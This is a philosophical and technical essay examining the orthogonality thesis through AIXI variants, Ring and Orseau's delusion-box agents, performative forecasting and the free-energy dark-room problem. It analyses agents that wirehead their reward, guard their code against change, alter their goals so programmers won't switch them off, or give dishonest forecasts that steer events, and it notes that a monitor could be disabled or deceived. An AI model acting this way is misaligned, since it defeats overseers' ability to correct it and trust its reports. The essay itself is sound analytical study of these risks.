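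Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI based on one machine can score close to the minimum when measured by another, and that any policy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum when measured by some machine. They regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory way to pick out the natural ones. Requiring a short program to translate between the chosen machine and a standard one would still leave the choice of standard machine open.

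The choice of reference machine matters for the orthogonality thesis because it determines how much weight each environment gets. Rewards are part of the environments, so weighting environments also weights goals. A claim that a paperclip maximizer and a theorem-prover have the same universal intelligence is therefore relative to a particular machine, but this doesn't show that certain goals exclude high intelligence.

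Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, offer a partial remedy. They allow environments to punish agents as well as reward them, so that rewards run from −1 to 1. Every agent π then has a dual, written $\overline{\pi}$, which acts as π would if it mistook rewards for punishments and punishments for rewards. Every environment also has a dual, in which each reward has the opposite sign. Alexander and Hutter show how to modify any reference machine so that an environment and its dual are equally complex. With such a machine,

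$$\Upsilon(\overline{\pi})=-\Upsilon(\pi)$$

An agent that excels at getting itself punished therefore scores as far below zero as its dual scores above zero. An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its score must equal minus itself and is therefore 0. If the paperclip agent ignores rewards, it loses 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 in the duals of the three environments, which cancels everything it earned and gives it the same score as an agent that repeats a single action forever.

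Alexander and Hutter note that one could instead take the absolute value of the score, which they think would fit Bostrom's thesis better. Somebody who gets every question wrong on a true-false test must know as much as somebody who gets them all right, and we might assume the wrong answers were deliberate. Alexander and Hutter treat the two measures as equally valid, with the original score measuring performance and the absolute value measuring the ability to push rewards consistently to an extreme. But taking the absolute value raises the score only of an agent that wants the opposite of reward. Most possible goals are neither reward nor its opposite, and a paperclip agent that ignores rewards still scores 0.

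The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whose work Alexander and Hutter list among similar measures, takes a more direct approach by weighting goals as well as environments. A measure of this kind can give the paperclip agent credit for its paperclips, but somebody has to choose the weights explicitly. If the tester gives most of the weight to goals that people have, an agent with a strange goal may get little credit for achieving it. If the tester weights every goal equally, Hibbard's result applies again.

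Bostrom's thesis doesn't need a complete scale of intelligence. It would be enough to take a highly intelligent agent and give it another goal while keeping its way of predicting and planning. We could call the original and changed agents equally intelligent because they predict and plan in the same way, without having to compare success at making paperclips with success at calculating digits of pi. This works only for agents whose way of predicting and planning is separable from their goals, and AIXI is the clearest example.

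### Putting another goal into AIXI

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a general agent that maximizes a utility function *u* over its histories of actions and observations. AIXI is the special case in which *u* is the reward at each step. With any other *u*, the agent chooses the policy π that maximizes

$$\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{k}\gamma_k\,u(h_k)\Big]$$

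where $h_k$ is the history up to step $k$, $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the average outcome when π acts in μ, and the discount factors $\gamma_k$ keep the total finite. The agent still weights environments by simplicity, learns from its observations and searches through every plan. Only the standard by which it judges the plans has changed.

Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence*, the best-known defence of the orthogonality thesis, makes its theoretical case by keeping the intelligence the same and changing only the goal. It pairs any measurable goal with a signal that rewards the agent for achieving it, then gives that signal to AIXI. An earlier draft uses a utility function instead and concludes that the thesis "seems trivially true" in this extreme case.

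The choice between a reward signal and a utility function matters more than it might seem. An AIXI agent rewarded for making paperclips maximizes reward, so if it found a way to send itself the maximum signal without making any paperclips, it would do that. People often call this wireheading and describe it as a machine abandoning its goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, reply that we were mistaken about what the goal was. If they are right, the agent with a reward signal has reward as its final goal and makes paperclips only while that is the best way to get it, so it isn't an example of a highly intelligent agent with paperclips as its final goal.

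The version with a utility function comes closer, but *u* depends on what the agent does and observes, not directly on how many paperclips exist. If *u* counts the paperclips that appear on a camera, the agent may prefer a good picture of paperclips to a warehouse full of them. A better *u* would have to estimate the actual number of paperclips from the whole history, and it is hard to say in general how a function could do that. Armstrong mentions the difficulty of connecting symbols to the things they stand for and sets it aside. So the construction works for any goal expressible in terms of the agent's own actions and observations. That range is enormous, but it may not include the paperclip maximizer as people usually imagine it.

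### Armstrong's case for agents in the real world

Armstrong says that the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom stated it is false if taken literally, because of exceptions much like those Bostrom covered with "more or less". For example, an agent whose goal takes twenty years to check won't get much done. Armstrong defends the restricted thesis that high-intelligence agents can exist with more or less any final goals, provided the goals are not too complex and don't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He claims only that such agents are possible, not that an agent could move freely from one goal to another.

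To get from AIXI to agents that could exist in our universe, Armstrong imagines a being with AIXI's impossible resources that wants to achieve some goal G. It tries to design an agent that could run on real hardware and would pursue G as effectively as possible. The designer can't exist, but only its design has to be possible. Someone who denies the thesis must therefore hold that, for some goal, this designer would fail, a society with huge resources and a million years to work on the problem would fail, and no course of training or evolution could ever produce the agent. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong.

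The claims on Armstrong's list are less damaging than they sound. The ideal designer would find the best possible agent with goal G, but that agent might not be very good. If Heylighen is right that a planner with a single detached goal would have too many combinations to search, the designer would fail because the task is impossible, just as a perfect engineer would fail to build a perpetual motion machine. Armstrong acknowledges that most of his claims follow from the first, which is that no efficient real-world algorithm with goal G can exist. Someone who already has a reason to believe the first claim gives up nothing more by accepting those that follow from it.

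There is some evidence specific to one item on the list. A denier must hold that a rich and highly motivated human society couldn't achieve G, which Armstrong thinks contradicts everything we know about human nature. If a powerful being threatened to destroy humanity unless it made as many paperclips as possible, people would surely make a great many. Heylighen could reply that they would rely on all their ordinary human values to tell them what is relevant and what to ignore. The society would be very good at making paperclips, but nobody in it would want paperclips for their own sake.

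The disagreement is then about what it takes for a system to have a final goal. Armstrong's informal test is that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. If it ends up making ice cream whatever happens, ice cream is among its goals. By this test, the frightened society has the goal of making paperclips. A stricter view requires something inside the system that represents the goal and guides its choices. On that view, the society's final goal is to survive.

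Armstrong proposes building a machine from two parts: a clever program whose main goal is its own survival, and a simple monitor that checks progress towards the goal G and is set to erase the clever program if there isn't enough. He compares this to a person with a gun to their head, who may work hard and skilfully at almost anything. The gun doesn't make the person any less intelligent. The proposal seems a sound way to build a dangerous machine, provided the clever program can't disable or deceive the monitor. But it supports Bostrom's thesis only if we treat the two parts as a single agent with a single goal.

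Armstrong also makes an argument about superhuman systems that depends less on threats. An Oracle, in his sense, is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including the likely results of different actions. If someone connected an Oracle to a human-level AI with goal G, the human-level AI could ask which of its options would best serve G and then take that option. The pair would be a superintelligent system with goal G. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say that either the Oracle or the human-level AI is impossible to build.

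This is Armstrong's best argument, because any intelligent planner must be able to predict the results of actions, and it would be odd if only planners with certain goals could get those predictions. But an Oracle that only compares plans won't invent any, so the human-level AI still has to think of the options. The argument also needs a human-level AI with goal G to begin with. For that, Armstrong relies on the wide range of human motives, from those of saints to those of serial killers, and on ways to extend that range by training agents, combining them or altering their goals directly. He admits that replacing a charity worker's wish to save lives with a wish for paperclips is more speculative than copying a motive that some human has had.

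He is more confident in rejecting what he calls convergence, the claim that every superintelligence people design would end up with one of a small set of goals. If convergence were true, designers would fail to prevent it even if they saw it coming and tried hard. He finds a weaker claim, that large categories of goals are out of reach, more plausible, and he concedes that his argument works less well against it. He says his results don't "prove" the thesis for agents people could build, though they make it more likely. For those agents, he claims only that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on final goals.

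### Agents that change their goals to influence others

Miller and colleagues ask whether the thesis holds when an agent has to live with other agents. In the strong form of the thesis, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal in any given environment. In the weak form, each such combination is possible in at least one environment.

In one example, a paperclip maximizer realizes that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would have no reason to believe it, since it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it alters its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, and lets them see the change, because it expects to produce more paperclips that way.

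Similar reasoning applies to bargaining and threats. If two agents must agree how to split $100 or get nothing, one that visibly hates getting less than $80 will probably get $80, unless the other has made itself just as stubborn. An agent that hates giving in to blackmail is a poor target for blackmailers. In each case, changing its goal helps the agent only if others can observe the change and the agent cares how they will respond. An agent that could fake the change would do better by its original goal, so the others have good reason to look for evidence that is hard to fake.

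Goals can change a great deal in this way. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that form an alliance, each adopting a half-and-half goal to win the other's trust. A powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its goal. The war would destroy so many thumbtacks that giving in looks better by their half-and-half goal. The former paperclip maximizer now wants a world without paperclips, although it had sensible reasons for both changes. It could have prevented this by making the first change on condition that it would never accept another that was worse by its original goal.

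How much agents change their goals depends on the competition they face. An agent far more powerful than any other around it needn't care what others think, and Miller and colleagues accept that the full thesis applies to it. An agent with a few powerful neighbours would probably make some changes. Miller and colleagues argue that in a hyper-competitive environment, where many agents with the same technology struggle for resources and the slightest disadvantage is fatal, the survivors would give up almost all of their original goals and might converge on nearly the same utility function. An agreement to limit the changes could prevent this, but every agent would be tempted to cheat.

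These cases count against only the strong form, as Miller and colleagues say, and they show only that some combinations of intelligence and goals are unstable. The agent needs both its intelligence and its original goal to see that changing the goal is worthwhile. Armstrong's restricted thesis survives because it concerns which agents are possible at a given time. The cases also don't support the idea that intelligence reveals which goals are worth having. The paperclip maximizer never discovers that paperclips are pointless, and a less intelligent agent in the same position would have kept its goal only because it failed to see how to get more paperclips.

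### From AIXI to machines that people could build

AIXI shows that an agent can, without contradiction, be ideally good at prediction and planning and have an arbitrary goal. This refutes the claim that the concept of intelligence rules out certain goals. It can't show that such an agent could exist with limited matter and time, and the strongest arguments for a link between intelligence and goals, such as Heylighen's, are about those limits. They don't apply to AIXI, which can check every plan and so doesn't need built-in values to select the ones worth checking.

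Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can come as close as one likes to AIXI's score, but "computable" here sets no limit on time or memory, and no one could build the table their proof uses. The table lists what AIXI would do in every situation that could arise during the first *k* steps, with *k* large enough that later rewards hardly matter. If the agent can receive any of ten signals at each step, the table needs 10<sup>100</sup> entries to cover what it might have seen after a hundred steps. Hibbard cites an estimate by Seth Lloyd that the universe contains no more than 10<sup>90</sup> bits of information. Nobody could work out the entries either, since that would require running AIXI.

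Unlike AIXI, real machines can start with knowledge of their environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that some agents do better than AIXI on Earth for this reason. AIXI would have to learn to drive from nothing, while a system designed for driving already knows about roads and pedestrians, though it would do worse than AIXI almost everywhere else. For machines that can be built, the question is therefore whether knowledge and skills acquired for one goal would serve another. Much of the knowledge would, since facts about how pedestrians move are as useful for hitting them as for avoiding them. Skills may transfer less well, as Chollet's example of people looking for the longest route suggests. A machine that had practised only safe driving might be rather bad at deliberately unsafe driving until it had practised that too.

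## Formal results when the goal is prediction, knowledge or survival

The construction that gives AIXI an arbitrary goal can also give it a goal that fixed definitions of intelligence measure. A designer can write a utility function that rewards correct predictions, knowledge or survival, and then work out what the agent would do. If one of these criteria were part of intelligence itself, we might expect an agent that pursues it for its own sake to be an ideal example of intelligence. The knowledge-seeking agent comes fairly close, but agents that pursue prediction or survival are liable to stop learning.

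### Prediction and compression

Suppose Ann wants to send Ben a long series of yes-or-no answers in as few bits as possible, and both have the same forecasting program. Ann starts with the interval from 0 to 1. Before each answer, the program assigns probabilities to "yes" and "no". Ann divides the interval in those proportions and keeps the part for the actual answer. At the end, she sends Ben a number from the final interval, and Ben can recover every answer by running the same forecasts.

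A narrow interval takes more digits to pin down. An answer to which the program gave probability *p* shrinks the interval by a factor of *p*, so it adds about

$$-\log_2 p \ \text{ bits}$$

to the message. If the program gave each of 100 answers a probability of 0.5, Ann needs 100 bits. If it gave 0.9 to every answer that came up, she needs about 15. Mistakes are expensive. A program that always puts 0.9 on one answer and is right 90 times out of 100 needs about 47 bits, because each of its ten misses costs 3.3.

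A compressor can also be converted into a predictor. A code that uses *L* bits for a message in effect assigns it probability 2<sup>−L</sup>, so a better compressor is a better predictor. The ideal case is Solomonoff induction, which weights hypotheses by the length of their descriptions and is the prediction method on which Hutter based AIXI, as *Universal AI as Imitation* explains.

Forecasters use the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. This is the code length with its sign reversed. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, note that developers of large language models also train them on this score. Prediction and compression are therefore the same criterion, so an argument about an agent that wants to predict also applies to one that wants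 to compress its experience.

A compression program can improve its result only by forecasting better, because the file is already fixed, but an agent can also act to make its future easier to forecast.

### Four agents and a delusion box

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring compared agents with different final goals in two papers. In the first, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011), they let AIXI-like agents rewrite their own code and posed what they called the Simpleton Gambit. The agent can get an extremely high reward, but only by giving up its intelligence and becoming something that takes the same default action forever. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, an agent that maximizes utility would accept, because no other option gives as much reward.

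The companion paper, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gives each of four agents a "delusion box". This device sits between the agent and the rest of the world, and the agent can program it to replace whatever its senses would have received. All four agents are variations on AIXI, with the same method of forecasting and planning. They differ only in their utility functions and in the weight they give to different moments.

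| Agent | What its utility function pays for | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward signal at each step | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a goal, once, and preferably soon | Shows itself those observations if that is quicker |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of its next input | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
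| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments by some distant date | Avoids relying on it |

If the reward-seeking agent expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will use the box once it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. The goal-seeking agent will use it at a much lower probability, because its utility halves with each step of delay. If three faked observations would count as success and real success takes ten steps, a 1 in 128 chance that the box exists is enough. This result arises partly because Ring and Orseau define the goal in terms of observations alone, as with the agent that counts paperclips on a camera.

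The prediction-seeking agent matters most for the fixed reading. The more complicated the right hypothesis is, the more errors an ideal predictor makes before settling on it. It therefore makes many errors before it learns exactly how the world behaves, but fewer before it learns that the world contains a delusion box. As soon as the agent believes the box exists, it programs the box to output something like an endless row of zeros. The agent then predicts every input correctly and receives nothing more from the world.

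An agent could still make prediction easier by simplifying the world, even if we count hiding from the world as cheating and require the agent to predict the world rather than its own input. A car park is easier to predict than a forest, so an agent that wanted its forecasts about the land to come true would have a reason to cut down the trees.

The knowledge-seeking agent starts with a large set of environments consistent with what it has observed, and its goal is to rule out as many as possible, weighted by their probability. The box doesn't help with this because the agent wrote the program that the box runs, so the output gives it no information about the outside world. Ring and Orseau conclude that only this agent behaves as its designers would expect, and that it may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. They present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments"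 rather than as theorems, though some of the arguments are proofs.

### Seeking information instead of predictability

Ring and Orseau describe the knowledge-seeking agent as in many ways the opposite of the prediction-seeking one, since it learns most when its expectations fail. This is awkward for the view that intelligence is about prediction. Good prediction requires knowledge, but an agent gains knowledge by exploring where its predictions are still bad, and an agent that wanted a perfect record of predictions would avoid doing so.

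But an agent that simply seeks out failed predictions can also get stuck watching random events that teach it nothing. This problem doesn't arise in Ring and Orseau's environments, which contain no chance, so every surprise reveals something about how the world works. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, places agents on a grid next to a tile that emits random signals. Two agents that seek unpredictable input stop exploring and watch the tile constantly, while a third, which seeks information, ignores it.

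*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) distinguishes the two kinds of agent as entropy-seeking and information-seeking. For a single observation, the quantity that the information-seeking agent maximizes is

$$H(o)-\sum_{\nu}b(\nu)\,H(o\mid\nu)$$

where $H(o)$ is the agent's uncertainty about the observation, $b(\nu)$ is its degree of belief in environment ν, and $H(o\mid\nu)$ is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew that ν was the true environment. An entropy-seeking agent looks only at the first term. If an agent already knows that a coin is fair, the next toss has an entropy of 1 bit, but all of that uncertainty would remain, so the information gain is zero. If the agent thinks that the coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, the toss has a lower entropy, about 0.81 bits. Chance accounts for 0.5 of this on average, and the remaining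 0.31 is what the agent can expect to learn about the coin. The entropy-seeking agent would rather watch the coin it understands completely.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, showed that the information-seeking agent doesn't treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, since a trapped agent has little left to discover. So of all these agents, it looks most like a scientist. But its final goal is odd, because once it knew everything about how its world works, it would value every action equally, including helping somebody and doing nothing.

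### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecaster doesn't need a delusion box to make its predictions come true. It may be enough for people to listen. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.5 if the forecaster announces 0.5, but rises to 0.95 if it announces 0.9, perhaps because people then prepare for the event and so help to bring it about. The expected logarithmic scores, using natural logarithms, are

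$$\text{announce }0.5:\quad \ln 0.5\approx-0.69$$

$$\text{announce }0.9:\quad 0.95\ln 0.9+0.05\ln 0.1\approx-0.22$$

A score closer to zero is better, so a forecaster that wants a high score announces 0.9. The true probability is then 0.95, so the forecast is wrong, whereas a forecast of 0.5 would have been exactly right. The higher forecast scores better because it makes the event less uncertain, which raises the score more than the inaccuracy lowers it.

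The logarithmic score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means a forecaster maximizes its expected score by reporting what it believes. But this holds only if the forecast has no influence on the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, while most later work on scoring rules has taken it for granted.

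Oesterheld and colleagues studied forecasts that can influence the event they predict. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. They proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where exactly one forecast is honest and some other forecast has a higher expected score. This can happen even when the forecaster has only modest influence. Suppose an event has a 60% probability if the forecast is 60%, and any other forecast moves the probability four-tenths of the way from 60% towards that forecast. Under the quadratic score, which is strictly proper, the best forecast is 80%. It raises the event's probability to only 68%, so it is 12 percentage points too high, but its expected score is 0.536, compared with 0.52 for the honest forecast.

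They also showed, under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, that an honest forecast almost never scores best unless it rules some outcome out. In a simulation with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated patterns of influence, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. For yes-or-no events, a scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small if the forecaster's influence has a known limit, but the rule must make accuracy enormously more important at some probabilities than at others. No rule can do this with three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, is more optimistic about yes-or-no forecasts and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model with audits.

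Honesty doesn't remove the problem entirely. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if they think others will, so three different forecasts would be honest: 10%, 60% and 90%. The logarithmic score ranks 10% and 90% equally because both leave the same small amount of uncertainty. An AI that maximized only its score would have no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, which would probably save the bank.

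None of this has to happen to a system that people only train to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues describe procedures that repeatedly adjust a forecast to fit the probabilities that the previous forecast produced, without rewarding the forecast for changing those probabilities. Any forecast that such a procedure settles on is honest, and which one it settles on depends on where it started. So a system can be trained to predict without ever steering anything, and prediction gives it a reason to steer only when it chooses its forecasts for their effect on the score.

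### The dark-room problem

Some neuroscientists think living minds already aim at something like prediction. According to Karl Friston's free-energy principle, organisms survive by keeping their surprise low. The surprise of a sensation *s* for an organism with a model *m* of its world is defined as −log *p*(*s* | *m*), which is again the code length. Free energy is an upper bound on surprise, and an organism can reduce it by improving its model or by acting to change what it senses.

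Critics ask why, in that case, animals don't find a dark room and stay there. Such a room is a kind of delusion box, though it needs no technology. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, quoted in *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, thinks the limited appeal of dark rooms shows that perception and action involve more than reducing surprise.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston answered that the critics were mistakenly considering $H(s)$, the variety of the sensations themselves, which a dark room does minimize. An organism instead minimizes $H(s\mid m)$, its average surprise given its model, and evolution has given most animals a model in which they don't live in dark rooms.

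Suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 1% to being in the dark and divides the other 99% evenly among sixteen daylight scenes. Nothing ever changes in the dark room, but each moment there has a surprise of −log<sub>2</sub> 0.01, or about 6.6 bits. Each scene outside has a surprise of only about 4 bits, even though the scenes vary constantly, so the animal leaves the room. A cave-dwelling animal with different expectations would stay, and Friston mentions that such animals exist.

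This answers the objection, but by making the expectation behave like a desire. An ordinary belief changes with the evidence. After a week in the dark, a good predictor would expect darkness, and the surprise would disappear. To get the animal out of the room, the expectation has to stay fixed despite the evidence and make the animal change its situation instead. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives the example of an inborn aversion to low blood sugar, written as a prior belief that one's blood sugar won't be low. In this sense, a hungry animal must "expect" to be fed while knowing that it is hungry, or it would never look for food.

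The mathematics allows any goal to enter in this way. Take any utility function *u* over a finite list of outcomes, and define a model by

$$p(s\mid m)=\frac{e^{u(s)}}{Z}\qquad\text{so that}\qquad -\ln p(s\mid m)=\ln Z-u(s)$$

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since ln *Z* is the same for every outcome, the action with the lowest expected surprise is the action with the highest expected utility. A paperclip maximizer is then an agent that finds a shortage of paperclips extremely surprising. Versions of the theory that also give actions credit for reducing uncertainty don't match this formula exactly, but they leave the same gap for preferences to fill. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* distinguishes agents with and without preferences. Someone in a laboratory who has to judge which way some dots are moving needs no preference about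 their direction, but a creature that has to feed itself needs preferences about what it senses.

The reply therefore brings goals back in and leaves open a criterion that had looked fixed. Thornton made a related point by imagining four camera robots at a football match that all minimize surprise but calculate probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in view, one does nothing because its model assigns blobs a high probability. Another wanders the stadium until it finds a tartan flag to look at, and a third recognizes an elephant on the pitch and flees. He argued that almost any behavior counts as reducing surprise if the way of assigning probabilities is left open.

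Friston replied that the environment settles the choice, because in any environment one model has the lowest free energy and selection will favour it. Clark doubted this, since many kinds of animal live in the same wood and it is unclear what it would mean for one of them to be optimal. Even if Friston is right, the restriction comes from what can survive in a given environment. A designer who keeps a machine supplied with electricity could give it expectations that evolution would have eliminated.

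### Survival, and the "fitness beats truth" theorem

In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code. They define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 whenever its code is the original and 0 otherwise. This agent stops exploring in some environments. Suppose a certain action deletes the agent's code for one step and then restores it. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it never tries the action again, so it would never discover that the action had become safe.

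Agents with other goals also come to act as if their goal were to survive. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box gets the maximum reward at every step for as long as nobody changes its code, so it guards its code. In a simplified case, Ring and Orseau show that its optimal behavior is identical to the survival agent's. An observer might conclude that it values survival for its own sake, although it protects itself only to keep getting the reward. The prediction-seeking agent needs to watch for threats but can't observe the world without risking a wrong prediction. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects itself, but survival alone doesn't achieve its goal.

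Chetan Prakash, Kyle Stephens, Donald Hoffman and colleagues argued in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021) that evolution could also favor survival over accurate perception. They compared two strategies for an animal choosing between, say, two territories based on what it perceives. The "truth" strategy estimates the most probable state of each territory and picks the one whose estimated state is better for the animal. The "fitness-only" strategy picks the territory with the higher expected fitness.

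Suppose territory A has a 40% chance of having the ideal amount of water, worth 10 units of fitness, and a 30% chance each of drought and flood, worth nothing. Territory B has a 60% chance of a state worth 6 and a 40% chance of one worth 5. The truth strategy goes by the most probable states, 10 against 6, and picks A. The fitness-only strategy compares averages, 4 against 5.6, and picks B. Prakash and colleagues proved that if an animal can have |X| different perceptions, and every fitness function and every set of prior probabilities counts equally, the chance that the fitness-only strategy strictly dominates the truth strategy is at least

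$$\frac{|X|-3}{|X|-1}$$

This is 78% for ten perceptions and 98% for a hundred. In their evolutionary model, a strategy that another dominates dies out.

The theorem depends heavily on how it defines the truth strategy. That strategy discards everything the animal believes except its single best guess, and few people who think evolution favours accurate perception have such a strategy in mind. In the example, the fitness-only strategy needs accurate probabilities for droughts and floods, so it makes better use of the truth than the truth strategy does. The theorem also counts every fitness function equally, including those in which two almost identical amounts of water have completely unrelated effects on an animal. This is a strong assumption, and the same problem makes the No Free Lunch theorem a poor guide to the actual world.

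Marlene Berke and colleagues (2022) further objected that the same perception can serve several goals. Someone may look at a stick to judge whether it would burn well, and later to judge whether it would make a good weapon, and the stick looks the same both times. In their evolutionary simulations, the perceptual systems that best served fitness represented the world more accurately as the number of independent goals increased. This suggests that accuracy and fitness conflict most in simple creatures with a single goal. For a general intelligence, accurate beliefs would be useful for almost any goal, including goals that have nothing to do with accuracy.

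Ring and Orseau's agents are better evidence that the candidate criteria conflict, because that evidence doesn't depend on a weak version of truth-seeking. Given a delusion box, the prediction-seeking agent uses it to replace its observations with predictable ones, while the knowledge-seeking agent keeps observing the real environment. The survival agent avoids anything that might be fatal. Anyone who holds that intelligent agents come to want what intelligence measures would have to say which of these three goals they come to have.

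### Counterexamples or further instances

A counterexample to the orthogonality thesis would be a final goal that a highly intelligent agent couldn't have. An agent that is excellent at prediction and wants only to predict is instead another instance of the thesis, with correct predictions as its goal rather than paperclips. Ring and Orseau's four agents show this unusually clearly because they all forecast in the same way. All four are excellent predictors, but only one wants correct predictions for their own sake, and that agent ends up observing only zeros.

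Agents with other goals predict well because they need to, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves a theorem to this effect. Earlier work had shown, within a particular framework, that anyone who could query an almost optimal and general agent could approximately reconstruct its environment from the answers, so the agent must contain a good deal of knowledge about its world. That result assumed an agent that never acts at random and can observe everything, and Cifuentes removed both assumptions. The theorem covers agents that can do many things, so it applies to a paperclip maximizer only if making paperclips requires general ability, as it surely would on any large scale.

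What an agent wants can still affect how much it learns. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* notes that knowledge-seeking agents learn their environment more effectively because they concentrate on exploring it. An AIXI agent that expects to be punished for exploring may never learn what its environment is like. If knowledge counts as part of intelligence, then of two agents that start out equally able, the one that seeks knowledge will probably become more intelligent. This gives a designer a reason to include some curiosity, but a paperclip maximizer with a long enough future would also have a reason to explore, since it might find a better way to make paperclips.

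In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau calls his agent "a new model of intelligence" and describes it as completely autonomous because it doesn't need a teacher to provide rewards. But he wrote the goal of seeking knowledge into the agent's utility function. The agent didn't reach that goal by reasoning, and Orseau could have given it a different one.

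## Philosophical arguments that thinking aims at truth

If thinking by its nature led to the goal of knowledge, an agent would not need a designer to give it that goal. Many philosophers hold that belief "aims at truth", but arguments from this idea can support very different conclusions. One is that a false belief is a mistake whatever the believer wants. Another is that a highly intelligent agent would value truth for its own sake, as a final goal, and a third is that it would be benevolent. Only a conclusion about final goals threatens the orthogonality thesis, because an agent whose only final goal is to make paperclips can still have mistaken beliefs.

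### From belief to the love of truth

In his essay "Deciding to Believe" (1973), Bernard Williams discussed the idea that beliefs aim at truth. He meant partly that we assess beliefs as true or false, and that to believe something is to believe that it is true. He used this to explain why nobody can form a belief just by deciding to. If someone offers you $1,000 to believe that it is raining, you can say that it is, but you can't simply believe it, because you would know that you had picked the belief for the money, regardless of whether it was raining.

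In "On the Aim of Belief" (2000), David Velleman asked how believing differs from imagining. A child who pretends that the bath is a lake also treats something as true, but she isn't mistaken, even though the bath is not a lake. Velleman answered that when we believe something, we treat it as true with the aim of being correct about it. This aim can be the believer's own intention, or it can belong to a part of the mind, such as the perceptual system, that adjusts the belief to fit the facts.

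An argument from here to a final goal could go as follows:

1. A belief is correct if it is true and mistaken if it is false.
2. An agent with beliefs has something in it that tends to keep them true.
3. In a more intelligent agent, this works better.
4. So a more intelligent agent wants its beliefs to be true.
5. It wants this for its own sake, not only because true beliefs are useful.
6. So it seeks the truth even about matters that make no difference to its other goals.

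Williams and Velleman support something like the first two steps, and the third is plausible. The fourth needs the extra premise that an agent wants whatever its parts work to achieve. But people's kidneys clean their blood whether or not they know about kidneys, and most people who do know want clean blood only to stay healthy. Velleman's point that part of the mind can aim at truth without the believer intending it makes the premise harder to defend.

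Even an agent that hated false beliefs for their own sake would not have to seek the truth about everything. It could avoid error by having no opinion. Someone who has never wondered how many blades of grass are in a lawn isn't mistaken about the number.

Decision theory shows which questions a paperclip maximizer would bother to ask. For an agent with utility function *u*, the value of an answer is

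$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u\mid a,\text{answer}]\Big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}[u\mid a]$$

where *a* ranges over the actions it could take. Suppose it can buy one of two mills. The first will certainly make 100,000 paperclips, while the second is equally likely to make 140,000 or 40,000, an average of 90,000. Without more information it buys the first. If it could find out how the second would perform, it would buy the better mill in either case and get an average of 120,000. The answer is therefore worth up to 20,000 paperclips. The number of blades of grass in the lawn wouldn't change its choice, so that answer is worth nothing.

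I. J. Good showed in 1967 that the expected value of information is never negative for an agent that can learn without using any resources and act on the answer as it likes. A paperclip maximizer would therefore have no reason to refuse such information on any subject, and it might study many subjects in case they proved useful. But it would stop when the expected benefit no longer justified the resources required, whereas an agent that valued truth for its own sake might go on. A mind that isn't curious for its own sake may never become very intelligent, but that is a claim about how minds develop and doesn't follow from the nature of belief.

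### Whether reasons for belief depend on goals

According to epistemic instrumentalism, we have reason to believe what the evidence supports because doing so serves our goals. Thomas Kelly argues against this view in "Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality: A Critique" (2003). Suppose you are looking forward to a film and someone blurts out how it ends. You have good reason to believe them, although the belief serves none of your goals and spoils the film. Kelly also considers trivial matters, such as whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed. Someone who doesn't care has no reason to investigate, but good evidence that he was would still give them a reason to believe it.

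Christopher Cowie answered with an argument from coincidence in "In Defence of Instrumentalism about Epistemic Normativity" (2014). Following the evidence is generally useful, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if our reasons for following it had nothing to do with that usefulness. An instrumentalist can add that we rarely know in advance which beliefs we will need, so it is useful to follow the evidence as a habit. This explains why we should have the habit, but Kelly seems right that you have reason to believe the film's ending even on the evening when the habit doesn't help you.

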